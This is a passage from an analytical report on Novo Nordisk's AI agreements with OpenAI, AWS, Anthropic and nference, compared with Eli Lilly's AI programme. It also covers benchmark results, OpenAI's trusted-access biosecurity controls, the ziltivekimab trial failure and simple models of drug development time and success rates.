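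The newest models are much better at some parts of medicinal chemistry than at others. GPT-6.2 Astra earned 95.4% of the points for assembling molecular structures. One question required models to join a central structure to two side groups while keeping a ring of 18 atoms. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all ten attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and produced a ring of 15 atoms.

GPT-6.2 Astra earned only about half the points for choosing between compounds and for predicting numerical properties. One question covers three related compounds that block PRMT5, a protein that cancer researchers are studying. The model has to predict how strongly each compound blocks the protein inside cells, how easily it passes through a layer of cells and how fast liver enzymes break it down. In experiments, compound 23 worked at a lower concentration, but compound 24 passed through the cells more easily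 and was broken down more slowly. Chemists face such trade-offs throughout lead optimisation. They can usually draw the molecules without help, so the model is weakest on the tasks where it could save them the most laboratory work.

OpenAI warns that these results don't show whether a model can discover new drugs or improve decisions in the laboratory. The questions come from published work, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

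Four days later OpenAI published laboratory results for its general models in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. The GPT-6 models designed proteins by reasoning and writing code, and laboratory tests found evidence of binding to five targets. This is relevant to Novo Nordisk's own protein engineering, though a protein that binds to a target still needs much more development to become a medicine.

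GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had struggled with a related task in June. OpenAI gave it groups of five similar proteins that a structure-prediction program had rated as likely to bind to a target, though only one in each group did. The model had the predicted structures, a computer and a web browser, but it succeeded in only 3.13% of cases, even with four attempts. OpenAI ran the test to look for dangerous abilities, but the result also shows that a drugmaker using the June version would still have had to make and test all five proteins.

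### Trusted access and biological misuse

A model that explains why an experiment with a virus failed could help a vaccine laboratory, but it could also help someone trying to grow a dangerous virus. Under its safety framework, OpenAI rates models by how much they could help with serious harm, and it treats GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. This rating broadly means that a model could give real help to people with basic technical training who want to make a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI found that the model fell short of "Critical", the top level.

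GPT-5.5 has the same "High" rating and is much more widely available, so the rating alone doesn't explain why OpenAI restricts GPT-Rosalind. The main difference is that OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to answer advanced biology questions that the general model may refuse, though it should still refuse requests that would clearly help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI also uses automated monitors on its general models that can block an unsafe answer as the model writes it. It does not use these for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, relying mainly on choosing its customers carefully, which it calls trusted access.

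To get access to GPT-Rosalind, an organisation must do legitimate scientific research with a clear public benefit. It must also have adequate governance, including safety oversight and measures to prevent misuse, and limit the model to approved users in a secure computing environment. OpenAI examines the organisation's purpose and planned use, and checks that applicants outside government are genuine businesses. Once a customer has access, OpenAI monitors use for signs of weapons work, hacking or research unrelated to the approved purpose. It can ask questions, restrict access or withdraw it.

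OpenAI argues that vetting lets legitimate scientists get full answers without giving everyone else the same help. A geneticist at an approved company is less likely to be refused when asking a detailed question about a virus. OpenAI also wants to give defenders an advantage. On 29 May, its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* introduced a programme that offers access to US government partners and to vetted developers of tools against biological threats. R&D World noted that the global opening came only days later.

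Sceptics of the access restriction can point to OpenAI's misuse tests, where GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored within three points of GPT-5.5 on all but one. On knowledge relevant to biological threats, it scored 81.1%, against 78.3% for GPT-5.5 and 81.67% for GPT-5.5 Pro, a version with roughly ten times the computing power. It did worse than both at finding faults in virology experiments. According to the system card, this was the only one of the six biological tests on which it fell below GPT-5.5, but the scores show it slightly lower on two others. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had a clear lead only in finding mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures, where it scored 53.31%, against 44.1% for GPT-5.5 and 49.58% for GPT-5.5 Pro. That test depends on hands-on knowledge that someone trying to make a weapon would also need, so the restriction holds back something useful. It can't do much to limit access to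 the abilities measured in the other tests, because the general models have them to about the same degree. The restriction is easier to defend as a way to limit who can use a model that refuses fewer requests.

Vetting is also a weak defence against someone inside an approved organisation. A drugmaker has many employees with the training to misuse biology, and without real-time blocking, OpenAI may notice a problem only after the model has answered. According to the system card, customers must limit access to people who need it, guard against misuse by insiders and remove users who no longer need the model. Much of the protection therefore depends on how well Novo Nordisk and other customers run their own controls.

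The restriction also puts small laboratories at a disadvantage, because they find it harder than large companies to prove that they have secure systems and formal oversight. OpenAI tried to reduce this problem with a plan announced on 15 October, *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*, which gives eligible laboratories sponsored access, but only at US universities. Limited access may also slow independent testing. LatchBio could run its benchmark on GPT-5.5 much as any paying customer could, but a group that wants to test GPT-Rosalind first needs OpenAI's approval.

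A large drugmaker can meet these conditions more easily than most applicants, since it already controls access to patient data and dangerous materials. The rule that only authorised staff may use the model could be more inconvenient. Novo Nordisk can build internal tools on GPT-Rosalind, but it can't let outside partners use the model through its account. Valo Health, which is looking for obesity and diabetes targets for Novo Nordisk, would have to apply for its own access.

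## Other AI suppliers and Eli Lilly's AI programme, 2024 to November 2026

Between August and November 2026, Novo Nordisk made AI agreements with Amazon, Anthropic and the health data company nference. The Amazon and Anthropic agreements cover many of the same areas as its April agreement with OpenAI. Eli Lilly started a project with OpenAI almost two years before Novo Nordisk announced its own, and has since bought a supercomputer and signed a series of deals with AI companies that design drugs.

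### Amazon's research hub in London

Novo Nordisk and Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced their agreement on 10 August. It makes AWS the drugmaker's preferred cloud provider and "strategic AI partner", according to *Novo Nordisk and AWS form AI partnership to speed drug discovery* (Pinching, 2026). Preferred doesn't mean exclusive, so Novo Nordisk can still use other cloud providers. The companies disclosed no price, length or minimum spending.

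The research takes place at a hub in Novo Nordisk's existing London offices, where AWS engineers work with the drugmaker's scientists. Robinson (2026) reports in *Novo Nordisk and AWS Partner on “AI Co-Innovation Hub”* that they aim to shorten the time from a drug target to the first human dose. That normally takes about five and a half years. The companies also want to connect genetic, imaging and clinical data so that early findings can influence the design of later trials.

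One of the tools is Amazon Bio Discovery, which TechTarget describes as an agent-based application for early research on antibody drugs. Antibodies are large proteins that bind to a specific target. Novo Nordisk's main products, insulin and semaglutide, are much smaller molecules, so the tool probably suits only part of its research. AWS is also supplying what it calls forward deployed engineers, who build systems alongside a customer's staff. Their help could be useful to Novo Nordisk, because disorganised data in older systems slowed the company when it extended NovoScribe to new documents.

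AWS's role overlaps heavily with OpenAI's. Both suppliers are supposed to help Novo Nordisk find drugs faster and make the rest of the company more efficient. AWS's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running AI agents, is meant to help with the second aim. Neither announcement explains how Novo Nordisk will divide the work between the two suppliers. AWS also supplies things OpenAI doesn't, such as data storage and a choice of models from several companies.

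Novo Nordisk is also working with Amazon's pharmacy, advertising business and clinic chain, One Medical, on new ways to promote treatments and get them to patients, according to *诺和诺德与亚马逊云科技达成战略合作，借助人工智能加速药物研发* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT168. This sales work may bring in money sooner than the research hub will. Eli Lilly was quicker than Novo Nordisk to sell directly to patients, and that helped Zepbound.

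### Anthropic's models for research and software

Anthropic's Claude was already writing most of NovoScribe's drafts when Anthropic and Novo Nordisk announced a broader agreement on 16 September. The agreement covers drug discovery and software development.

For drug discovery, Novo Nordisk will first test Claude Science, which Anthropic launched in June, on selected research tasks. The platform connects scientific databases, analysis tools and specialised agents, according to Mills (2026) in *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio*. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind and its plug-ins are similar, and a Novo Nordisk scientist could ask both systems the same question about a gene. Novo Nordisk and Anthropic will also develop tools for problems that Novo Nordisk's scientists have identified, but the companies haven't named them.

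The software part may produce results sooner, because staff can find out within days whether a program works, whereas a drug target takes years to prove. Agents that write and test code can help build programs that clean trial data or connect databases, which Novo Nordisk considers essential for spreading AI through the company. OpenAI's Codex competes with these agents.

The announcement includes no price, duration or exclusivity clause and, unlike the OpenAI agreement, no deadline. Its assurance about data governance and human oversight is about as general as the one in April.

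Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in the announcement that AI could compress a century of biological and medical breakthroughs into a decade. For medicines, this would require much faster trials as well as better models. At the pace Paul and colleagues measured, a new drug would spend eight of those ten years in trials and regulatory review, even if discovery took no time.

### nference's hospital records

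The third agreement draws on patient records, which a language model can't supply. nference (2026), a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, announced on 18 November that it would work with Novo Nordisk on obesity, diabetes and heart disease. It has access to the records through partnerships with US hospital groups, including the Mayo Clinic, Duke Health and Vanderbilt University Medical Center. According to Scott (2026), the records include doctors' notes, laboratory results, scans, and genetic and protein data from samples that patients agreed to give.

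nference will analyse these records alongside Novo Nordisk's own trial data on a federated platform. Federated software generally goes to where the data are stored and brings back only the results, so hospitals don't have to hand over their files. The companies want to learn how obesity and related diseases progress, which drugs might work well together, and how to design trials that measure general health as well as weight.

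A trial assigns treatments at random and measures everyone in the same way, but it usually ends after a year or two and leaves out many patients with other illnesses. Hospital records can cover more varied patients for longer, but doctors choose who gets which drug, so patients on different drugs may differ in other ways too. The comparison of tirzepatide and semaglutide from US medical records had this kind of problem because the two groups were on different doses. Trial data can help researchers check a pattern they find in the records. EconoTimes' *Novo Nordisk and nference Plan AI Research Into Cardiometabolic Disease* (2026) describes the purpose as studying outcomes beyond weight loss. If two obesity drugs lead to similar weight loss, insurers could use better evidence on heart disease to decide which one to pay for.

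The agreement also includes a framework for how the partners would start new health companies together if they found a good idea, which is where the phrase "joint venture" comes from. They have not named any such company or disclosed financial terms.

nference overlaps with OpenAI only in the analysis. It has more in common with Valo Health, which also looks for drug targets in long-term patient records. Novo Nordisk might like to have GPT-Rosalind examine nference's data, but it would need the right to do so under nference's agreements with the hospitals.

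### What several suppliers offer, and what they cost

The best model changes often, because a new release from any supplier can be much better than the last. A drugmaker that already has contracts with two suppliers can move work to the better model within weeks and negotiate prices from a stronger position. It is also less exposed if one supplier has an outage, raises its prices or restricts which biology questions its models will answer.

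A second model can also check the first one's work. If GPT-Rosalind and Claude give different answers about whether a protein is a promising target, a scientist knows to look more closely. Agreement proves less, because both models were trained on much of the same literature. Both could also easily make the mistake LatchBio found, of favoring the literature over new data.

The models are cheap for a large drugmaker, so most of the extra cost of using several suppliers comes from staff time. Novo Nordisk has to review each supplier's security, connect each system to its data and teach staff to use it. If each of its roughly 66,000 employees spent one hour learning a second system, that would take about 40 years of full-time work. Regulated tasks require more work because, under the FDA's draft guidance, evidence for a Claude-based tool wouldn't automatically cover the same tool running on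 an OpenAI model. Each additional supplier with access to unpublished trial data also adds another place where the data could leak.

Some competitors have concentrated more of their spending on one supplier. The American drugmaker Merck plans to invest up to $1 billion in a partnership with Google Cloud that covers research, manufacturing, sales and office work, according to the consultancy Darwin Research. But Merck also works with Isomorphic Labs, Google DeepMind's sister company, to design cancer drugs. Few of the largest drugmakers seem to use one supplier for everything.

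Novo Nordisk can keep costs down by giving each supplier a distinct job. The current division is partly sensible, since Claude drafts study reports and nference provides patient data. It is weakest in early research, where OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS all have broad, similar assignments. Testing all three on the same tasks for a few months would be a good way to choose between them, provided the company acts on the results.

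### What Orchestra Bio adds to OpenAI's tools

On 20 October, OpenAI announced that it had bought Orchestra Bio, a startup whose AI agents help drug companies manage development programmes. OpenAI plans to combine Orchestra's staff and technology with Rosalind, its family of life sciences models and tools. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Acquires Orchestra Bio to Develop AI Tools for Drug Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not disclose the price or a release date for the combined tools.

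A drug programme involves hundreds of tasks that depend on each other. Before a first human trial, one contractor may be running the animal studies while another makes the drug and the company's own staff prepare the application to the regulator. OpenAI says these groups often use disconnected systems. Orchestra's agents monitor studies, track timelines and identify possible delays. If a contractor delayed an animal study's final report by three weeks, an agent could detect the new date, link it to the trial application that depends on the report, and warn the people who have booked hospitals for the first patients.

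GPT-Rosalind works on the science instead. If its analysis indicated that a molecule needed another toxicity test, Orchestra's agents would then track how that test affected the schedule. OpenAI wants to connect the two, so that a scientific result leads directly to the next steps in the programme.

This is a plausible way to save time, because some of the delay in drug development comes from planning and handovers. For example, an agent could shorten the gap between two trials by flagging early that a document is running late. But a schedule based on a wrong date could itself cause a delay.

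Prior (2026) writes in *Novo Nordisk (NYSE: NVO) Expands AI Drug Discovery Push Through OpenAI’s Rosalind Platform* that the purchase directly benefits drugmakers like Novo Nordisk and relates to the company's active pipeline, but cites no source. The article also suggests that AI could help with target selection and molecule design for CagriSema, but Novo Nordisk settled both years ago and had applied for approval of the drug ten months before the purchase. Mills, who got the news from OpenAI, names Novo Nordisk as an OpenAI partner but not as an Orchestra user. Neither company is known to have said that Novo Nordisk uses Orchestra.

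### Why AI companies compete for drugmakers

OpenAI and Anthropic have so far been strongest in coding and cybersecurity, according to Mills, and are looking for new markets. Investors told Axios that a key question as AI companies go public is how far they can expand. Mills also cites prestige as a motive, since an AI company would like to be able to say it had cured cancer.

Scientists' use of the models probably brings in only a few million dollars a year from a large drugmaker. A company-wide contract can be worth far more, as Merck's deal with Google shows. This helps explain why OpenAI's agreement with Novo Nordisk extends to factories and offices, and why OpenAI bought a company that manages drug programmes. Software that tracks every study is also harder to replace than a model that answers questions.

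OpenAI works with Novo Nordisk, Amgen, Moderna, Sanofi and Eli Lilly. Anthropic works with Novo Nordisk and Genmab, and Sanofi's staff use its Claude models, so the two suppliers share at least two large customers, Novo Nordisk and Sanofi.

Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, an AI biotech startup, for about $400 million in April, according to a report in The Information that Mills cites. In September, Anthropic announced a biology laboratory and said Claude had helped discover an enzyme system with similarities to the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Some scientists thought the company had overstated the finding.

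Anthropic can use experimental results from its laboratory to improve its models, but the laboratory could also make the company a competitor of its customers, because an AI company that finds a good drug target can license it or develop a drug itself. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced a drug that competes with Novo Nordisk's. But a drugmaker that shares unpublished ideas with a supplier that has its own biologists has good reason to want strict contract terms on who may see those ideas.

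### Eli Lilly's AI programme

Eli Lilly's first announced project with OpenAI, in June 2024, was to use OpenAI's generative AI to look for new antimicrobials, drugs that kill or stop microbes, to treat infections that existing drugs no longer cure. The project was narrower than Novo Nordisk's agreement because it addressed a stated medical problem and did not promise to change the whole company. No drug candidate from it is publicly known.

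Eli Lilly has since put more emphasis on its own computing. In October 2025 it announced it was building a supercomputer with 1,016 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips to train models on its experimental data. Novo Nordisk shares Gefion, whose chips are older and slower, with other customers. A company that owns its supercomputer doesn't have to wait for computing time, but it pays for the machine even when it is idle.

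In January 2026 Eli Lilly and Nvidia announced a joint laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area and said they would invest up to $1 billion in it over five years. Eli Lilly's scientists work there with Nvidia's engineers. The companies plan to connect automated experiments to AI models in a loop, in which a model proposes molecules, the laboratory makes and tests them, and the results are used to train the model further. Novo Nordisk's London hub with AWS has a similar mix of staff, but its announced purpose is to apply AWS's tools to Novo Nordisk's data.

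In September 2025, Eli Lilly launched TuneLab, which gives small biotech companies access to models that Eli Lilly trained on its own research, including data on how the body handles hundreds of thousands of molecules and how safe they are. Eli Lilly put the cost of producing the data at more than $1 billion. Before paying to make a new molecule, a biotech company can use a model to predict, for example, whether it is likely to be toxic. Novo Nordisk has no close equivalent to TuneLab.

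In return, the biotech companies help train the models. TuneLab uses federated learning, in which each company trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes. Eli Lilly combines these changes without seeing the underlying molecules. Each new participant should improve the predictions for everyone, including Eli Lilly. The gain depends on how many companies join and whether their experiments are similar enough to combine.

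Eli Lilly also pays outside companies to design drugs. Robinson counts 16 AI partnerships in 2025. In January 2024, Lilly agreed to pay Isomorphic Labs $45 million upfront and up to $1.7 billion in milestones for small molecules against several targets. Its August 2025 deal with Superluminal Medicines, worth up to $1.3 billion, covers obesity and related diseases. Superluminal works on the receptor family that includes the GLP-1 receptor, so this deal competes most directly with Novo Nordisk. The agreement with Insilico Medicine followed in 2026. These maximums are lower than that of Novo Nordisk's deal with Valo.

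| | Novo Nordisk | Eli Lilly |
|---|---|---|
| Announced work with OpenAI | Whole company, April 2026 | Antimicrobials, June 2024 |
| Supercomputer | Customer of Gefion (1,528 H100 chips) | Its own (1,016 Blackwell Ultra chips) |
| Joint hub with a technology company | AWS, London, price undisclosed | Nvidia, San Francisco Bay Area, up to $1 billion over five years |
| Outside data | Hospital records through nference | Biotech companies' data through TuneLab |
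| Largest AI discovery deal mentioned here | Valo Health, about $4.8 billion at most | Insilico Medicine, $2.75 billion at most |

Eli Lilly's AI programme is stronger than Novo Nordisk's in computing and chemical data, but neither company has shown that its AI work produces better medicines. Ruberry (2026) notes in *Novo to partner with Anthropic on drug discovery efforts* that Eli Lilly, Merck and Roche have invested in AI but have largely used it to make staff more productive and to design trials.

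### What a competitor can't buy

GPT-Rosalind alone can't give Novo Nordisk a lasting advantage over Eli Lilly. As a US company, Eli Lilly could apply for access from the start, and Anthropic and AWS also sell to Novo Nordisk's competitors. One company might still get more from the same model by choosing better questions or acting on the answers sooner, but that lead would last only until competitors copied its method.

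Unpublished data are harder to copy. A record of a failed compound can save a chemist from making a similar one, and journals rarely publish such failures. Eli Lilly probably has more of these records, since by Schuhmacher and colleagues' count it tested almost four times as many active ingredients as Novo Nordisk. Novo Nordisk's records are likely to be most extensive in diabetes and obesity, where it has run large trials for decades, and they would be most useful for drugs in those fields.

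Data could also help companies choose better targets, which may matter more than speed. In Paul and colleagues' model, 34% of drugs pass Phase 2. Raising that to 50% would produce almost one and a half times as many medicines from the same number of projects. Patient records like nference's are a reasonable place to look for better targets, though AI companies have so far shown no advantage in Phase 2.

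On 2 December, Novo Nordisk announced the opening of a research site in Waltham, near Boston (*Novo opens state-of-the-art AI lab and launches global incubator program*, 2026). The company invested $250 million in the site, which includes an autonomous laboratory where robots can run experiments day and night (Robinson, *Novo Invests US$250m in AI-Powered Research Lab Facility*, 2026). Young biotech companies can apply for space and funding there from early 2027.

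Chowdhry reports in *Ginkgo Bioworks To Build Autonomous Lab At Novo’s New U.S. R&D Site* that Novo Nordisk is buying the robots and software from Ginkgo Bioworks, so competitors can buy similar equipment, though not the results Novo Nordisk gets from it. A laboratory that never closes has 168 working hours a week, about four times as many as one with a single shift, but it won't produce four times as many useful results, because cells still take days to grow and someone has to decide which experiments are worth running. The system can connect to AI agents that write experimental protocols, which would let Novo Nordisk test a model's suggestions quickly and keep a record of which ones were wrong.

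Faster trials would save the most time. In Paul and colleagues' model, 96 of the 162 months from target to market come after the first human dose. Halving the two earliest stages, where an AI model that reads papers and ranks compounds can help a great deal, would save 15 months, while cutting trials and review by a quarter would save 24. Shortening them depends mostly on finding patients, making enough of the drug and deciding quickly what to do after each result. A large drugmaker can get better at all of these whichever AI model it uses.

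Eli Lilly's lead in obesity drugs did not come from its recent AI programme. Zepbound went on sale six months before the company announced its work with OpenAI and almost two years before it launched TuneLab.

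## What can be measured by December 2026

By 5 December 2026, Novo Nordisk had not publicly named a drug candidate from its work with OpenAI, reported that the work had saved any time, or announced that the integration was complete. It had also not said whether it would meet its own deadline, which was less than four weeks away.

Little of this is surprising after eight months. In Paul and colleagues' model, getting from a target to the first hits takes 12 months, so a project that began on the day of the agreement would still be looking for hits. If OpenAI's models had doubled the pace, Novo Nordisk's chemists would have found their hits in October and would now be improving them. Drug companies seldom announce hits, so outsiders probably wouldn't hear about even such a large speedup.

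Savings on paperwork could appear sooner. Dawber said in May that AI was already shortening the year and a half between a trial's last patient visit and the first application. The OpenAI agreement was only a month old then, so most of that reduction must have come from earlier tools such as NovoScribe.

Novo Nordisk has mostly talked about what AI could do. In the company's September announcement of its work with Anthropic, Doustdar said that AI "can help us increase productivity in R&D" and that he wanted Novo Nordisk to become the world's most AI-driven healthcare company. He mentioned projects with other technology partners but gave no results from them.

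Prior wrote in October that Novo Nordisk had already integrated OpenAI's Rosalind model into its core research, again without naming a source. It also told investors to look for the effect of AI in coming trial results, including those for CagriSema. The CagriSema results will be poor evidence of that effect because the drug predates the agreement.

### Novo Nordisk's strategy and results since April

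On 21 September Novo Nordisk held its first strategy day for investors since March 2024. By 2030 it wants to launch more than five drugs with annual sales of several billion dollars each, and to serve more than 60 million patients. It also aims for drugs that are not yet on the market to bring in more than 150 billion kroner in 2035, equal to nearly half of its total sales in 2025. Novo Nordisk did not mention AI in the release that lists these goals.

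Drugs that launch by 2030 would need to be about ready for Phase 3 now, because Phase 3 and regulatory review together take four years in Paul and colleagues' model. Novo Nordisk must therefore have chosen most of these molecules years before the OpenAI agreement, though AI could still help it run the trials and write the applications.

The shares fell 7.7% that day and 10.4% over three days, to their lowest level since April, according to B.T.'s *Novo-aktien fortsætter nedtur efter opdateret strategi* (2026). Analysts and investors had wanted more concrete targets and were worried about growth in weight-loss drugs. Kongskov (2026), in *Analyse*, described Novo Nordisk as expanding into blood and liver diseases and starting to treat people with obesity more like consumers who choose between brands. Doustdar conceded that he had to rebuild investors' trust, but said he would not judge the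 strategy by the share price.

The third-quarter results, published on 4 November, beat analysts' expectations. Adjusted sales rose 4% at constant exchange rates to 79.2 billion kroner, and adjusted operating profit rose 27% to 31.7 billion, according to Novo Nordisk's *Novo raises full-year outlook on continued GLP-1 momentum*. Sales of obesity drugs grew 22%, according to trend.at's *Starke Wegovy-Nachfrage beschert Novo Nordisk Gewinnsprung* (2026).

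The Wegovy pill brought in 5.4 billion kroner, against a forecast of 4.5 billion, and 1.2 billion of that came from outside the United States. Morningstar's *Novo Nordisk Lifts Outlook as Rollout of Wegovy Weight-Loss Pill Continues* (2026) reports that the shares rose 4.5% on the day. It also gives reasons for caution. Semaglutide's patent protection had ended during the year in India, Canada and Brazil, and finance chief Knudsen was about to leave after 27 years at the company.

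Novo Nordisk now expects 2026 sales to change by −2% to +2%. In February it had predicted a fall of 5% to 13%. The midpoint of the forecast rose by nine percentage points, or roughly 28 billion kroner based on 2025 sales.

Eli Lilly is still growing much faster than Novo Nordisk. The table uses the companies' third-quarter figures and converts kroner to dollars at the rate in Morningstar's article. The details of Eli Lilly's forecast come from trend.at's *Abnehmspritzen beflügeln Eli Lilly* (2026).

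| | Novo Nordisk | Eli Lilly |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, third quarter of 2026 | 79.2 billion kroner (about $11.9 billion) | $24.4 billion |
| Growth from a year earlier | 4% at constant exchange rates | 39% |
| Previous forecast for 2026 sales | −6% to 0% | $85–87 billion |
| New forecast for 2026 sales | −2% to +2% | $91–92 billion |
| Profit forecast for 2026 | Raised | Lowered because of acquisition costs |

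Eli Lilly's *Lilly reports third-quarter 2026 financial results, raises full-year guidance* (2026) attributes the growth mainly to Mounjaro and Zepbound. Three of Eli Lilly's drugs now sell more than everything Novo Nordisk makes, according to *Eli Lilly gegen Novo Nordisk* (2026), an article on the German investor site AktienCheck.

In late November, *Eli-Lilly-Aktie gegen Novo-Nordisk-Aktie* (2026), on the German site finanzen.net, put Novo Nordisk ahead in obesity pills and Eli Lilly ahead in obesity injections and in obesity drugs under development. Injections are the larger market. EMARKETER estimated that Eli Lilly's Zepbound had roughly 60% of that market in the spring, and Morningstar describes Novo Nordisk as still losing share to Zepbound.

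Novo Nordisk began selling the Wegovy pill in the United States in January 2026, three months before its agreement with OpenAI, so it would be a mistake to credit OpenAI with the pill's success. The company had already spent years working on how to get semaglutide through the stomach, and has sold an earlier semaglutide tablet, Rybelsus, for diabetes since 2019. Novo Nordisk may have used OpenAI's models to help plan production or advertising for the Wegovy pill since April, but it hasn't reported doing so. A new product, lower prices and launches in several countries would explain the sales without any contribution from OpenAI.

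On 17 November Doustdar set Novo Nordisk a further goal, to become the world's fastest company at developing new medicines. Sturm (2026) reports in *Mike Doustdar vil gøre Novo til verdens hurtigste* that Doustdar told a meeting of private shareholders in Copenhagen that the company was already moving much faster than a year earlier.

The goal of faster development is hard to check because development time depends heavily on the disease. Novo Nordisk's main obesity trials measured weight after 68 weeks, while a trial that counts heart attacks can take five years. A company could lower its average development time by dropping its heart disease drugs, without developing any drug faster. A fair comparison would match drugs for the same disease at the same stage, but few companies have enough such drugs for a meaningful average.

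### What the failure of ziltivekimab cost

Speed also matters less if the drug doesn't work. Novo Nordisk got ziltivekimab, an antibody that blocks the inflammation-promoting protein IL-6, when it bought the American company Corvidia Therapeutics in 2020. It hoped that reducing inflammation would lead to fewer heart attacks. In the Phase 3 trial ZEUS, more than 6,300 people with diseased arteries, chronic kidney disease and signs of inflammation received either a monthly injection of the drug or a placebo.

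On 31 July 2026 Novo Nordisk announced that ziltivekimab had failed to reduce heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular disease. The hazard ratio was 0.99, meaning these events occurred at 99% of the rate on placebo. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.88 to 1.11, so a small benefit or a small harm remains possible. More people had serious infections on ziltivekimab than on placebo, a known risk of blocking IL-6.

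The company wrote down ziltivekimab by 4.6 billion kroner, or about $690 million. A write-down lowers an asset's value in the accounts, so this one took no cash out of Novo Nordisk that quarter. The figure also excludes most of the trial's cost, because drugmakers generally record research spending as an expense when they incur it. Because of this write-down and another of 4.1 billion kroner in manufacturing, reported operating profit fell 9%, while adjusted operating profit rose 27%.

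Investors took a larger loss. The US-listed shares fell $4.54 to close at $47.08, according to Osborne's *Cronus onus*. The 8.8% fall reduced market value by roughly $20 billion and was more than three times their gain on the day of the OpenAI announcement.

Ziltivekimab lowered free IL-6 and C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, as intended. It had also done well in Phase 2, but that trial measured the marker and was far too small to show an effect on heart attacks. The target turned out to be wrong, at least for these patients.

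Better reading of the literature might not have helped, because large genetic studies published in 2012 had linked weaker IL-6 signalling to less coronary heart disease. A language model asked to review the evidence would probably have recommended the target too. Nobody has shown that a model can reliably spot such a failure before Phase 3, though one that did would be worth far more to Novo Nordisk than the company is likely to pay for GPT-Rosalind.

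Ziltivekimab may still have a use. Novo Nordisk is continuing two other large trials, one in people with heart failure and one in people who have just had a heart attack, and expects results in the first half of 2027.

### How much time faster research could save

The time a drug needs is the sum of the time it spends in each stage. If t is the usual length of a stage and s is how many times faster the company completes it, then:

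new total = t₁/s₁ + t₂/s₂ + … + t₈/s₈

With no speed-up, every s is 1, and the eight stages in Paul and colleagues' model add up to 13.5 years. The first three stages (target-to-hit, hit-to-lead, and lead optimisation) take 4.5 years, and they are the ones AI helps with most. Making all three twice as fast saves 2.25 years, which shortens the whole process by 17%. Computer engineers call this calculation Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster.

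| Change | Years saved | New total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three stages twice as fast | 2.25 | 11.25 years | 17% |
| First three stages three times as fast | 3.0 | 10.5 years | 22% |
| First three stages instant | 4.5 | 9.0 years | 33% |
| All three trial phases a quarter shorter | 1.6 | 11.9 years | 12% |
| One year less between last patient visit and application | 1.0 | 12.5 years | 7% |

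The second row corresponds to Insilico's claim that rentosertib took 18 months to go from target to preclinical candidate. The third row shows the most time AI could save by speeding up only early discovery. Even if Novo Nordisk had a perfect molecule on the day of the agreement, it could not sell the drug until spring 2035, so the drug could contribute only a few months of sales to the company's goal for that year.

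Doubling the speed of a whole stage is also hard, because a model may speed up only part of the work. Suppose a round of lead optimisation takes four weeks: one to design molecules and analyse results, and three to make and test the molecules. If a model cuts design and analysis to one working day, the round still takes 3.2 weeks. With the same number of rounds, lead optimisation would fall from 24 months to about 19. To halve it, the model would also have to propose better molecules, so that chemists needed fewer rounds.

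Novo Nordisk could gain the year shown in the last row of the table on drugs already in trials. The calculation also assumes that each stage starts only after the previous one ends. A company that already prepares for Phase 3 while Phase 2 is running will gain less from faster planning, because some of that work is not delaying the trials.

### How many more medicines better targets could produce

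AI could also reduce the number of failures. On Paul and colleagues' figures, the chance that a drug candidate entering Phase 1 becomes a medicine is 0.54 × 0.34 × 0.70 × 0.91, or 11.7%. The table shows what happens to 100 candidates if one of these success rates improves.

| Scenario | Pass Phase 1 | Pass Phase 2 | Pass Phase 3 | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rates | 54 | 18.4 | 12.9 | 11.7 |
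| Phase 2 rate rises from 34% to 50% | 54 | 27 | 18.9 | 17.2 |
| Phase 1 rate rises from 54% to 75% | 75 | 25.5 | 17.9 | 16.2 |
| Phase 2 rate rises to 50%, Phase 3 rate falls to 48% | 54 | 27 | 13 | 11.8 |

If 50% of its drugs succeeded in Phase 2, Novo Nordisk would get one medicine from about every six candidates, compared with one from every eight or nine at the usual rates. The higher Phase 1 success rate that Roland reports for small companies using AI would produce almost as many approvals, but it would send many more drugs into Phase 2. The company would still need 4.6 Phase 2 programmes for each medicine, compared with 3.1 at the 50% Phase 2 rate.

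In the last scenario the gain disappears. A company can raise its Phase 2 success rate just by letting weaker drugs continue, but those drugs will then fail in Phase 3, where failure costs more. Ziltivekimab counts as a Phase 2 success. A better early test would have lowered that rate and saved Novo Nordisk money.

Nobody will be able to measure a change of this kind at Novo Nordisk soon. A researcher would need about 70 completed Phase 2 programmes to have an 80% chance of telling a true Phase 2 success rate of 50% from one of 34%, by the usual statistical standard. Schuhmacher and colleagues counted six Novo Nordisk approvals from 29 active ingredients in 17 years. An improvement of this size would have raised that to about nine, a difference that could easily be luck.

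### Results from drugs that AI helped to find

Other companies started earlier, and some of their drugs have reached patients. Rentosertib is the most informative case because its developers used AI to choose both its target and its molecule. Xu and colleagues reported its Phase 2a trial in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, with 17 or 18 patients in each group. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was receiving which treatment.

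The main purpose was to test safety. Side effects occurred in 12 of the 17 people on placebo and 15 of the 18 on the highest daily dose. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath, which normally declines as the disease scars the lungs. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. The difference of about 119 millilitres would matter to patients if it lasted. But the groups were small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −10 to +250 millilitres, so chance could explain the difference. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years.

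Early signs like these can be misleading, as they were for REC-994, a drug from the AI company Recursion. Recursion used image analysis to identify the known compound as a possible new treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain. In a Phase 2 trial with 62 patients, the higher dose appeared to be shrinking the malformations on scans taken after a year. This apparent effect disappeared with longer follow-up, and Recursion ended the programme in May 2025.

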